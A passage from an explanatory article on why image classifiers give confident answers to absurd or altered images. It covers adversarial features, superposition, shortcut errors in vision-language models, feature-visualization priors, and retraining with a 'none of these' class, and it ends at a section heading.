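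The figures for selected pixels probably overstate how much information the pixels themselves contain. The original network kept the pixels that supported its own answer, in both the training and test images, so their positions may reveal that answer to the new network. Consistent with this, the new ResNet-20s were right 92.49 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the original networks. The positions of random pixels cannot reveal an answer, yet networks trained on them still classified about half of the images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A few dozen scattered pixels therefore contain real information, though perhaps not enough for 92 per cent accuracy.

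Many different sets of pixels also seem to work. One ResNet-18 was 94.8 per cent accurate on the pixels it had selected, but a second ResNet-18 with different starting weights was only 25.8 per cent accurate on them. Yet when Carter and colleagues trained one architecture on the pixels selected by another, it learned to use them. The training photographs contain far more predictive patterns than a network needs, and networks trained separately end up using different ones.

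To test whether people can also use the selected pixels, the researchers showed four participants 100 CIFAR-10 images, first with 5 per cent of the pixels, then with 30 and 50 per cent. The networks had classified all of these images correctly with at least 99 per cent confidence. With 5 per cent of the pixels, the participants averaged 19.2 per cent accuracy, while people who see whole images get roughly 94 per cent right. The participants did better than guessing, presumably because blue pixels suggest a ship or an aeroplane. Four people are a very small sample, but their accuracy was over 70 percentage points below the networks'.

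Carter and colleagues tested Inception v3 on ImageNet, where this convolutional network classifies about 77 per cent of the validation photographs correctly. It needed on average 9 per cent of an image's pixels to stay at least 90 per cent confident, and these pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. New networks trained on 10 per cent of each image's pixels reached 71.4 per cent accuracy.

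Across a sample of 1,000 photographs, the pixels that were enough for Inception v3 to classify an image confidently were concentrated along the borders, although the objects are usually near the centre. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but the search method explains part of the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the faster, gradient-based search also favoured the edges, whereas the slower search found different pixels that worked just as well. The result shows that border pixels are enough for a confident answer, but not that the network depends on them when given the whole photograph.

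The size of the subset may be a useful warning sign. Images that the CIFAR-10 networks got wrong had smaller sufficient subsets than those they got right, even though the networks' lower confidence in them should have made the subsets larger. Averaging several networks made the subsets larger, and so did randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during training and testing. Random deletion lowered accuracy on normal test images by 1 to 3 percentage points but raised it on distorted ones by 5 to 6. Carter and colleagues regard both methods as partial remedies, because the patterns are still in the data.

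### Training on labels that look wrong

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument about the tiny changes that produce adversarial examples. It proposes that such a change often fools the classifier because it alters a pattern that people can't see but that really does predict the label.

Suppose a faint pattern raised certain pixels by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in every photograph of a dog, and lowered the same pixels by 0.01 in every photograph of a cat. The pattern would predict the label perfectly, so a network would likely learn it. But lowering those pixels by 0.02 in a photograph of a dog would turn the dog's pattern into the cat's, and the photograph would still show a dog.

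To make this precise, Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature as a function $f$ that gives each image a number, and use labels $y$ of 1 and −1 for two classes. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

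$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

The faint pattern is useful but not robust. If $f$ is 1 for the dog's version and −1 for the cat's, the first average is 1 and the second is −1. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so it treats this feature the same way as the shape of the ears.

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, the researchers built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. They took a picture of, say, a ship, changed it very slightly until a standard network classified it as a frog, and labelled it "frog", though a person would still see a ship. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unaltered images with their original labels. In one version they chose the new labels at random. In another they followed a fixed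 rule, such as labelling every ship "frog". The table gives the accuracy on the unaltered test images, where "restricted ImageNet" is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

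The most striking result is in the last row, where a network trained by the fixed rule got 43.7 per cent of the normal CIFAR-10 images right, more than four times the rate of guessing. If it had learned only that things shaped like ships are called frogs, it would have misclassified every real ship. It must therefore have learned a good deal from the invisible changes, which had given the images labelled as frogs something in common with photographs of real frogs.

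In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features from the training images. They used a robust network that had undergone adversarial training, in which an attacker keeps altering the training images to cause mistakes. For each training image, they took an unrelated photograph and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust network's second-to-last layer. The new images should therefore contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A network trained on them in the normal way had good accuracy and also resisted attacks fairly well. When they used a standard network to make the images instead, a network trained on those images had good accuracy but almost no resistance. The fragility thus depends partly on the data, and ordinary training can produce a more robust network if the data contain fewer fragile features.

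The theory also explains why adversarial examples often fool several networks. Two networks trained on the same kind of photographs will tend to learn some of the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered for a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images.

### Features or bugs

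In a published discussion of this work, Preetum Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples can also exist without any such feature. He constructed changes that exploited something peculiar to one network. They fooled that network but did not transfer to others, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say that their findings do not exclude other causes. They claim that many adversarial examples come from useful features, which is weaker than their title suggests. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs".

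Gabriel Goh raised a different problem, which is that the invisible changes might contain a weak trace of visible features that a network could learn from. He measured this for the version with random labels and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. This explanation is less likely for the version with a fixed rule, where the visible features of the original object consistently point to the wrong class.

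It is also unclear how far the useful features extend beyond the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes them as carrying useful information that is reliably present in real-world data. But the test images in these experiments came from the same collections as the training images. A pattern can predict the label throughout CIFAR-10 because of how the dataset's makers collected the pictures, just as rulers predict cancer in dermatologists' photographs. The experiments don't show whether a feature that predicts "frog" is such a pattern or a real property of frogs that people can't see.

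Fooling images probably work through both features that networks share and quirks of individual networks. A second network of the same design often gave Nguyen's evolved images the same label, but the dots that fooled one image encoder worked poorly on another.

### Features that share a direction

A different explanation starts with how networks store features. Inside a network, an image becomes a list of activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Many researchers think that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. A network that has more features than dimensions cannot keep all of the directions at right angles, so some must overlap. This arrangement is called superposition. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, the value that the network reads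 off for feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active at once. If three others are fully active and overlap with "dog" by 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, they add only 0.1 to the reading. But someone who can choose the input could weakly activate fifty features, at 0.2 each, that all overlap with "dog" by 0.1. Together they add 50 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.0, as much as a real dog would. As in the linear account of Goodfellow's team, many small effects add up because someone has chosen the input to give them the same sign.

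*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial changes once their features began to share directions (superposition), but hesitated to apply this to real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of this vulnerability. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how often each feature appeared, which changes how much the features overlap. Vulnerability generally rose with the overlap, and adversarial training reduced both.

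They also interpret the experiment with relabelled images differently. They think the invisible changes slightly activate many useful features in an odd combination, and that a network trained on the changed images still learns those features and can use them on normal images. This would explain the network's accuracy on normal images even if the photographs contain no faint, frog-like pattern.

There is less evidence from full-sized networks. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more of these features than normal images did.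 In the last stage, the stronger of two attacks raised the average from 126 to 351. But nobody can directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could not test whether reducing it makes the network more robust.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues show that overlap alone can cause adversarial examples. They invented a task where each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. No input is misleading, so fragile patterns of the kind that Ilyas's team describes can't occur. Adversarial examples appeared when the network had fewer dimensions than classes, and the changes that fooled it closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, but 1,000 attempts to find such examples failed when it had as many dimensions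 as classes. They conclude that whether a feature is fragile depends on how the network stores it, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

They looked for the same effect in vision transformers by inserting a narrow layer before the final scores. An attack that makes the classifier label a truck as a car also changes other scores, for instance raising "ship" and lowering "horse". If overlap between the class directions causes these side effects, the two should match. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but the classifier's accuracy was then only 58.7 per cent. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was still 0.34 when the layer had one dimension for each class.

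Superposition can cause adversarial examples, but it seems to explain only a modest part of how attacks work on a CIFAR-10 classifier that performs well. It may matter more on ImageNet, where networks such as ResNet-18 compute a thousand class scores from 512 dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the transformer results are correlations at the final layer and do not identify the features in between. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that overlap is necessary, and regard their account as adding to earlier ones.

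Both explanations could apply to absurd images. A search that is free to change every pixel can activate features in combinations that no photograph contains, and it can use fragile patterns as easily as overlapping directions. But the experiments all started from normal images or artificial data, so applying their results to static and black squares is an inference.

### Errors on pictures that nobody optimised

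If networks learn shortcuts, they should also make mistakes on pictures that nobody has adjusted to fool them. Geirhos and colleagues mention a green, hilly landscape without animals that a network described as a herd of grazing sheep. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) showed that familiar objects in strange poses easily fool networks. Most photographs of buses show them upright, and a network can presumably learn that view instead of the bus itself.

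The poses are an intermediate case, because the researchers did search for them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the method as an attack that has full knowledge of the network's weights and can rotate a three-dimensional object in any way. The search changes only the pose, so it can't add dots or static, and every image it finds is a view of a real kind of object.

More recent tests use vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 pictured animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. When asked how many legs each animal had, five leading models were right 2.1 per cent of the time, although they had correctly named and counted everything in the unaltered pictures.

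The altered animals were one of seven tasks, which also included logos with an extra stripe, flags with a missing star and chessboards with an extra row. Average accuracy over all seven was 17 per cent, and 76 per cent of the answers would have been right for the familiar version. When the models were shown pictures such as a five-legged puma and asked directly whether this was an animal with four legs, they answered correctly only about a quarter of the time.

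This is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. Nearly every puma in the training data has four legs, so recognising the puma is enough to answer the question. The models recognise the whole animal and ignore a detail, which is the opposite of the mistake classifiers made with the evolved images. In both cases, the models use information that was sufficient in training.

Vo and colleagues did not report probabilities, so their results don't show that the models were confident in the sense of a high softmax score. But the errors were very stable. Repeating each experiment five times changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point, and asking the models to check their answers barely helped. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17 to 38 per cent, which suggests that familiar surroundings encourage the usual answer. Writing the subject's name on the picture,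 such as "Adidas" on a logo with four stripes, had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

The models' vision encoders, the parts that process the picture, seem to capture the extra leg, but the rest of the model makes little use of that information. When Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoders' output, it got the leg counts right 95 per cent of the time.

GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, did similarly badly. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair was normal, and in the other an image generator had changed the number of some part, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. The models chose from four answers.

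| Test | Normal pictures | Altered pictures | Usual count given for altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, five models | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, people | 98.9% | 97.5% | not given |

The newer models appear to do much better on altered pictures, partly because the tests differ. Vo's pictures often required counting many small items, such as a flag's stripes, while Alzahrani's team mostly kept the numbers low and sometimes made more obvious changes, such as giving a giraffe five heads. The multiple-choice format made little difference, since average accuracy was still 46.8 per cent when the models had to fill in the number themselves.

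Some of these errors have become fairly rare. The models were right about 82 per cent of altered houses and 78 per cent of altered flags and food. But they were right about only 20 per cent of altered insects and other bugs, and gave the usual number for 73 per cent of them. The models gave the usual number about two thirds of the time when a part had been removed, compared with 22 to 36 per cent when one had been added.

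Larger models did better in most families, but size did not guarantee a good result. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9 per cent, but scored only 47.5 per cent on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, had the highest accuracy on altered pictures, 64.6 per cent.

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must recognise the subject from the picture. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points when the researchers blurred everything except the parts to be counted, and by the same amount when they warned the models that some pictures had been altered. They ran most of the tests with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and turning it on for four of the models added only 3.8 points on average. The study does not include the strongest commercial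 models of autumn 2026, which may do better, especially if they can zoom in on parts of a picture. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, tools for doing this, its accuracy rose by only about two points, because it answered most questions without using them.

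## When does the same search produce a recognisable picture?

An unrestricted search that follows the gradient of a class score usually produces something like static. Researchers have obtained recognisable pictures of objects such as bananas, volcanoes and table lamps by restricting the images that the search can reach, by training the classifier to withstand small changes to an image, and by adjusting the image at many resolutions at once. These searches still maximise a score that a network learned from data, so maximisation alone does not explain the absurd results.

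### Priors written by hand

In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and changed it step by step towards whatever a network would classify as a banana. This did not work very well until they also required the image to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. Any restriction or penalty that keeps an optimised image close to natural ones is called an image prior.

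Without a prior, the search fills the image with high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) do not fully understand why, but think part of the cause is how convolutional networks shrink an image from layer to layer. Some layers move their filters by several pixels at a time, or merge each small block of values into one. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. A long search tends to add some of what the network really detects, but the noise still dominates.

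The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbours. In a simple version, the search maximises

$$z_c(x) - \lambda \sum_{i \sim j} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels. The gradient of the penalty pulls every pixel towards the average of its neighbours, so fine noise survives only if it raises the score a good deal. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. A Gaussian blur with a width of one pixel keeps about 95 per cent of a wave that repeats every 20 pixels, but only about 1 per cent of one that alternates from pixel to pixel. Both methods also weaken real edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, is slightly better in this respect.

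Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step. Noise that raises the score only when it lines up with particular pixels may be strengthened in one step and weakened in the next, whereas a banana remains recognisable after moving a few pixels. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, then by up to 8 more, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and rescale it by up to 5 per cent. DeepDream, the technique that grew out of the Google post, also searches at several scales, starting with a small version of the picture and enlarging it, so that broad shapes form before fine detail.

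Engineers can also change the gradient without penalising anything. Olah and colleagues describe an image as a sum of waves, scaled so that natural images have equal energy at every frequency. A step of a given size then moves the broad waves much further than the fine ones. Every image is still possible and the best-scoring images stay the same, but the search may reach different ones. They could not tell whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also changes which images it reaches. Results kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the search had not settled. With every other prior switched off, though, the rescaling seemed to reduce noise.

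MACO, a stricter method, fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in a dataset, so the search can change only the phase, which determines where the waves line up. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), this makes the pictures more realistic and works even for the largest vision models. Simpler priors are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adopts the 2017 method because plain ascent often produces high-frequency artefacts.

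DeepDream became popular for strange versions of ordinary photographs, in which the search has no chosen class. It picks a layer of the network and strengthens whatever that layer already responds to, by maximising the sum of its squared activations $a_i$. The gradient of that sum is

$$\nabla_x \sum_i a_i^2 = 2 \sum_i a_i \nabla_x a_i$$

so each feature gets a push in proportion to its current strength. If a cloud activates a bird feature three times as strongly as a fish feature, the bird gets three times the weight. The cloud then looks more like a bird, which activates the feature further, until a detailed bird appears in the sky. Mordvintsev and colleagues used a network trained mostly on pictures of animals, and the shapes it found in clouds were mostly animals.

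### How much weight to give the prior

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the choice as a trade-off between images that people can interpret and images that really activate the network. They propose drawing images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of an image among natural images, $s(x)$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the score counts. Of all distributions with the same average score, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

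Suppose a photograph scores 10 and a patch of static scores 30, but the static is $e^{1000}$ times less probable as a natural image. At $\beta = 10$ the photograph is still far more probable under $q$. Above $\beta = 50$ the static's advantage of $20\beta$ in the exponent exceeds 1,000 and the static becomes more probable, so the prior only delays over-optimisation in this example.

Nobody knows $p(x)$, so every prior is an approximation. Zhou and colleagues argue that hand-written penalties match natural images poorly and add artefacts of their own. They instead use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and test it on features from the image encoder DINOv3.

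### Searching inside an image generator

The three researchers behind the fooling images of 2014 tried a learned prior two years later. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers, called the code, into an image. It had been trained to rebuild ImageNet photographs from their activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. Alongside it, a second network was trained to distinguish the rebuilt images from real ones, which pushed the generator towards realistic results.

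The search changes only the code $y$:

$$\max_y \; z_c(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert$$

At each step, the computer calculates how the pixels should change to raise the class score, then how the code should change to move the pixels that way. The second calculation removes most of the noise from the first, because no small change to the code makes the generator draw that noise. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within a range based on real photographs, which substantially improved the pictures.

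Many of the results look almost real, with a single table lamp in the middle of the picture or a sharply drawn bird. Codes from later layers of the network gave whole objects, while codes from early layers typically gave repeated fragments, perhaps because each number in an early code controls only a small part of the image. The researchers chose the settings that produced the best-looking images. Even with a good prior, they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated the network and how recognisable it was.

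The same generator produced worse pictures with GoogLeNet, and worse still with ResNet-50, though both are more accurate than CaffeNet. It seems to work best with networks that resemble the one it learned to invert. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are also deeper, which may have weakened the gradient.

### Training the classifier to resist small changes

Adversarial training leaves the search alone and changes the classifier. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each photograph, while adversarial training lowers the worst loss within a small neighbourhood of it:

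$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y)\right]$$

For each training image $x$ with label $y$, an attack takes several gradient steps to find a change $\delta$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

A linear classifier with two classes shows what this does to a faint but predictive pattern. Suppose the classifier puts a weight $a$ on one pattern, which is present with strength $s$ in images of the right class. The margin, the lead of the correct class, is $as$. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers it to

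$$a(s - \varepsilon)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 3 and $s$ is 2, increasing the weight makes the worst case worse, so the best weight is zero. If $s$ is 10 instead, the pattern is still worth using. The gradient of a linear score is its weights, so a search on the robust classifier would change the strong pattern and leave the faint one unchanged.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50 this way on ImageNet with $\varepsilon = 3$. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 numbers, shifts each by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two of the 256 levels in a digital photograph. To generate an image, they drew a starting picture from a bell curve fitted to the training photographs of the class. They then took 60 gradient steps to lower the loss for that class, staying within a distance of 40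 from the start and using no penalty on noise and no generator.

Random samples from this procedure show recognisable objects and animals. The starting pictures helped, since they already had the usual colours and rough layout of the class. But on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the search also turned photographs of other classes into pictures that resembled the target class.

They measured image quality with the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The Inception Score rises when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. FID measures how much a network's activations on the images differ from its activations on real photographs, so a lower FID is better.

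| Images | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 331.9 | not given |
| BigGAN, a leading generator of the time | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Search on the robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |

Santurkar and colleagues give a sensible explanation for the disagreement. Their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so they are likely to produce the confident predictions that raise the Inception Score. The score is itself a learned proxy for image quality, and a search for high class scores can raise it more than it improves the images' realism.

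The robust network gave better pictures than the same design after ordinary training, although it was less accurate on ImageNet (45 per cent compared with about 76 per cent). *MAGIC* (2022) reports that gradients become more structured as $\varepsilon$ grows, and uses a "quasi-robust" classifier with a small $\varepsilon$ to keep accuracy high while still synthesising images.

It is less clear why robust gradients look meaningful to people. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that this happens when a classifier is less sensitive to changes that lead away from natural images than to changes that lead from one natural image to another. They prove that the gradients of such a classifier point approximately along the set of natural images, and that a classifier outputting the true class probabilities has this property. They also distinguish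 weak and excessive robustness from a level in between that matches this ideal classifier, so more robustness is not always better.

Ordinary training does little to constrain a classifier's gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its cross-entropy loss or accuracy. For logits, this follows because softmax depends only on their differences. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a search on the logit then follows $\nabla z_c + \nabla g$ and could produce a pattern that has no influence on the classifier's answers. Adversarial training would not remove this freedom, because it too depends only on the probabilities. It does constrain the gradient of the loss, which the attack follows during training, and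 Santurkar's team used this gradient to make their images.

### Adjusting the image at many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained natural-looking images from ordinary CLIP models without retraining them or using a generator. They write the image as a sum of components $P_r$ with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}(P_r)\right)$$

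Resizing stretches every component to full size, and the tanh function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all components together to raise the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and a phrase's embedding.

This changes the gradient greatly. Suppose the score's gradient with respect to the sum inside the tanh is 0.001 for the red channel of every pixel. The 1 × 1 component has one red value, which affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is about 50. Each red value in the finest component has a gradient of only 0.001. If the gradient instead alternates between 0.001 and −0.001 from pixel to pixel, the contributions to the 1 × 1 value cancel, and only the finer components respond. Changes that shift many neighbouring pixels in the same direction therefore grow much faster than noise.

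The method takes only 100 steps. At each step, Fort and Whitaker also apply random shifts of up to 56 pixels and add noise to 32 copies of the image. Optimising plain pixels gave the familiar noise. Adding the random changes and averaging several CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture, and the full method gave a natural-looking one. The resolutions were also not enough without the random changes. A single CLIP model was enough, though some models worked particularly badly for no obvious reason.

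The finished images include volcanoes, city streets and national flags. Their power falls with the square of the frequency, as it does in natural photographs, though part of this may come from the method itself, which favours broad changes. Fort and Whitaker admit that they have no complete theory of why absurd solutions become so rare. The search can still exploit the score in other ways, such as by writing the prompt into the image, because CLIP gives a high similarity to a picture of the right words. To prevent this, they subtracted the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition".

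Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) added a more objective test in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They applied the method to Gemma 3, a vision-language model with a separate image encoder, and searched for images whose activations in a chosen layer matched those of a word. They asked GPT-5, which played no part in the search, what each image showed. Among images made from the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and 70 per cent of the seasons when the question named the category ("What animal is in the image?"). Without this hint, only the animals were reliably recognisable. Wybitul and colleagues note that people are a stricter test than a second model, and that a failed search does not prove the concept is missing, because the prior may exclude the form in which the network represents it.

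### Does the concept come from the score or from the prior?

These results may mean that the learned score contains the right concept but a search over plain pixels misses it. Fort and Whitaker favour this view and conclude that models trained only to recognise images contain rich information about how to generate them. The results may instead mean that the score lacks something essential, which the prior supplies.

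The simplest priors give the best evidence for the first reading. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels contains no information about bananas, so the shape of the banana must come from the network. The same is true of the multi-resolution method, which can represent any image, including static. A generator trained on ImageNet, by contrast, has learned what ImageNet photographs look like. Olah and colleagues warn that learned priors give the most realistic pictures but make it unclear what came from the prior and what came from the network.

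The second reading is also partly right. OpenCLIP gave nearly blank squares higher average scores than real photographs, and Fort and Whitaker's images show that models of this type also give high scores to recognisable pictures. The score apparently rises for both kinds of image and does not reliably favour the recognisable ones.

Separating the two readings requires keeping the prior fixed while changing what the classifier has learned. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2016 by training three new networks, each on the 1,000 normal ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered versions of them. To make the altered classes, they cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged them at random for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. They then ran the same search with the same generator. The normal classes often produced whole, sharp objects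 in realistic colours, while the altered classes produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurred ones.

The generator had learned only from normal photographs, so it cannot be the source of those alterations, which is good evidence that the pictures depend on the classifier. It is weaker evidence about ordinary ImageNet networks, because the networks tested here had been trained to distinguish a whole dog from a cut-up one, which made it unusually useful to learn how the parts fit together. A cleaner experiment would train one network only on whole photographs and another only on cut-up ones, run the same search on both, and ask people to describe the results without knowing which network produced them. If both networks gave whole objects, the arrangement of the parts would have to come from the prior.

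*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares an ordinary classifier with a robust one, using the same diffusion procedure, random seed and class label. The robust classifier leads to better images, so the quality of the classifier's gradient matters even when a strong prior does much to shape the image.

These experiments suggest that classifiers learn a good deal about what their classes look like, but that their scores can still be high for images unlike any photograph. The prior rules out such images, and adversarial training makes the classifier itself rule out some of them.

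### A recognisable picture of the wrong concept

When Mordvintsev and colleagues searched for images of dumbbells, the results showed dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. They suggest that the training images may never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Their prior concerned general image statistics and contained no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the network. A person would recognise the dumbbell and could easily mistake the picture for proof that the network had learned the right concept.

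Santurkar's team found a similar mistake in a robust network trained only to distinguish horses from zebras. When they searched for a "horse" starting from photographs of zebras, the zebras did not turn into convincing horses, because the network appeared to associate the class with blue sky. Adversarial training can leave such an association in place because it removes patterns that a small change can erase, and a blue sky is too large and visible for that.

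Such pictures can be more informative than photographs. If a network gives a high score to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the grass may or may not have contributed. If the search adds grass to an image that started without any, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues, the grass probably raises the score, though the picture does not show by how much. To find out whether the network needs an arm in the picture to recognise a dumbbell, one would have to test it on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor.

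## Can a classifier be taught to say that it does not know?

A search for absurd images would find nothing if the classifier gave low confidence to every image that shows none of its classes. Researchers have tried to get closer to this by training networks on such images, changing the last layer, and adding separate detectors. Most tests of these remedies use images collected in advance. A remedy can pass these tests and still fail against a search, because the search can look for any image that the repaired network gets wrong.

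### An extra class for fooling images

The most direct remedy is to add the missing "none of these" class and fill it with fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by evolving CPPN patterns that fooled a first network, putting them in an extra class, and training a second network on the enlarged dataset. They then evolved new images against the second network. Half of the images in the extra class came from the first generation of each run and half from the last, so the class contained a range of patterns.

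On MNIST, they did this for fifteen networks in a row, adding new fooling images each time, until the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set. The error rate on normal digits stayed at about 1 per cent. The median confidence in the newly evolved images was 99.99 per cent for the first network and 99.15 per cent for the fifteenth. It dropped to 72.52 per cent for the fourth network and 76.13 per cent for the seventh, but rose above 97 per cent in the next round both times. The search showed no sign of running out of fooling images.

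ImageNet gave a very different result. After one round of retraining, the median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, and the error rate on normal photographs stayed at 42.6 per cent. The extra class held 9,000 images, about seven times as many as a normal class, and retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. They tested the second network on 70 pictures from PicBreeder, the website where people breed recognisable CPPN pictures. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had never seen CPPN pictures like them, so it had learned to recognise the general style of CPPN pictures. This explains why the same search did so badly the second time, but it gives no reason to expect the network to reject static or scattered dots.

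Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on three networks, with three kinds of search, using 10,000 fooling images for training and 2,000 for validation. The table gives the median confidence across the thousand classes, in per cent, before and after retraining.

| Search | AlexNet before | AlexNet after | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | ViT-B/16 before | ViT-B/16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
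| CPPN patterns | 90.81 | 83.97 | 51.62 | 60.05 | 79.48 | 75.42 |
| Raw pixels | 99.91 | 99.72 | 79.51 | 2.60 | 99.49 | 99.95 |
| One pixel at a time | 96.85 | 97.24 | 98.02 | 99.72 | 99.61 | 99.99 |

Retraining clearly helped in only one case, raw-pixel evolution on ResNet-50. Even there, the mean confidence was 16.06 per cent, well above the median of 2.60, so some classes must still have had high-scoring images.

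However, Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so the extra class could use only the features that the earlier layers already computed. This probably explains why CPPN patterns still fooled AlexNet, when they had mostly failed against the AlexNet that Nguyen's team retrained from scratch. ResNet-50's features apparently happened to separate dense noise, but not sparse dots, from photographs.

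The figures for the one-pixel search are also not directly comparable. Gupta and colleagues allowed 150,000 tries per class after retraining, up from 50,000 before, because the confidence was still rising when the original budget ran out. They describe this in their summary as "slightly higher query budgets", although the budget tripled. Retraining the last layer slowed the search but didn't stop it. Nobody has yet reported what happens when ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 is retrained in full on these images.

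### Low confidence on noise

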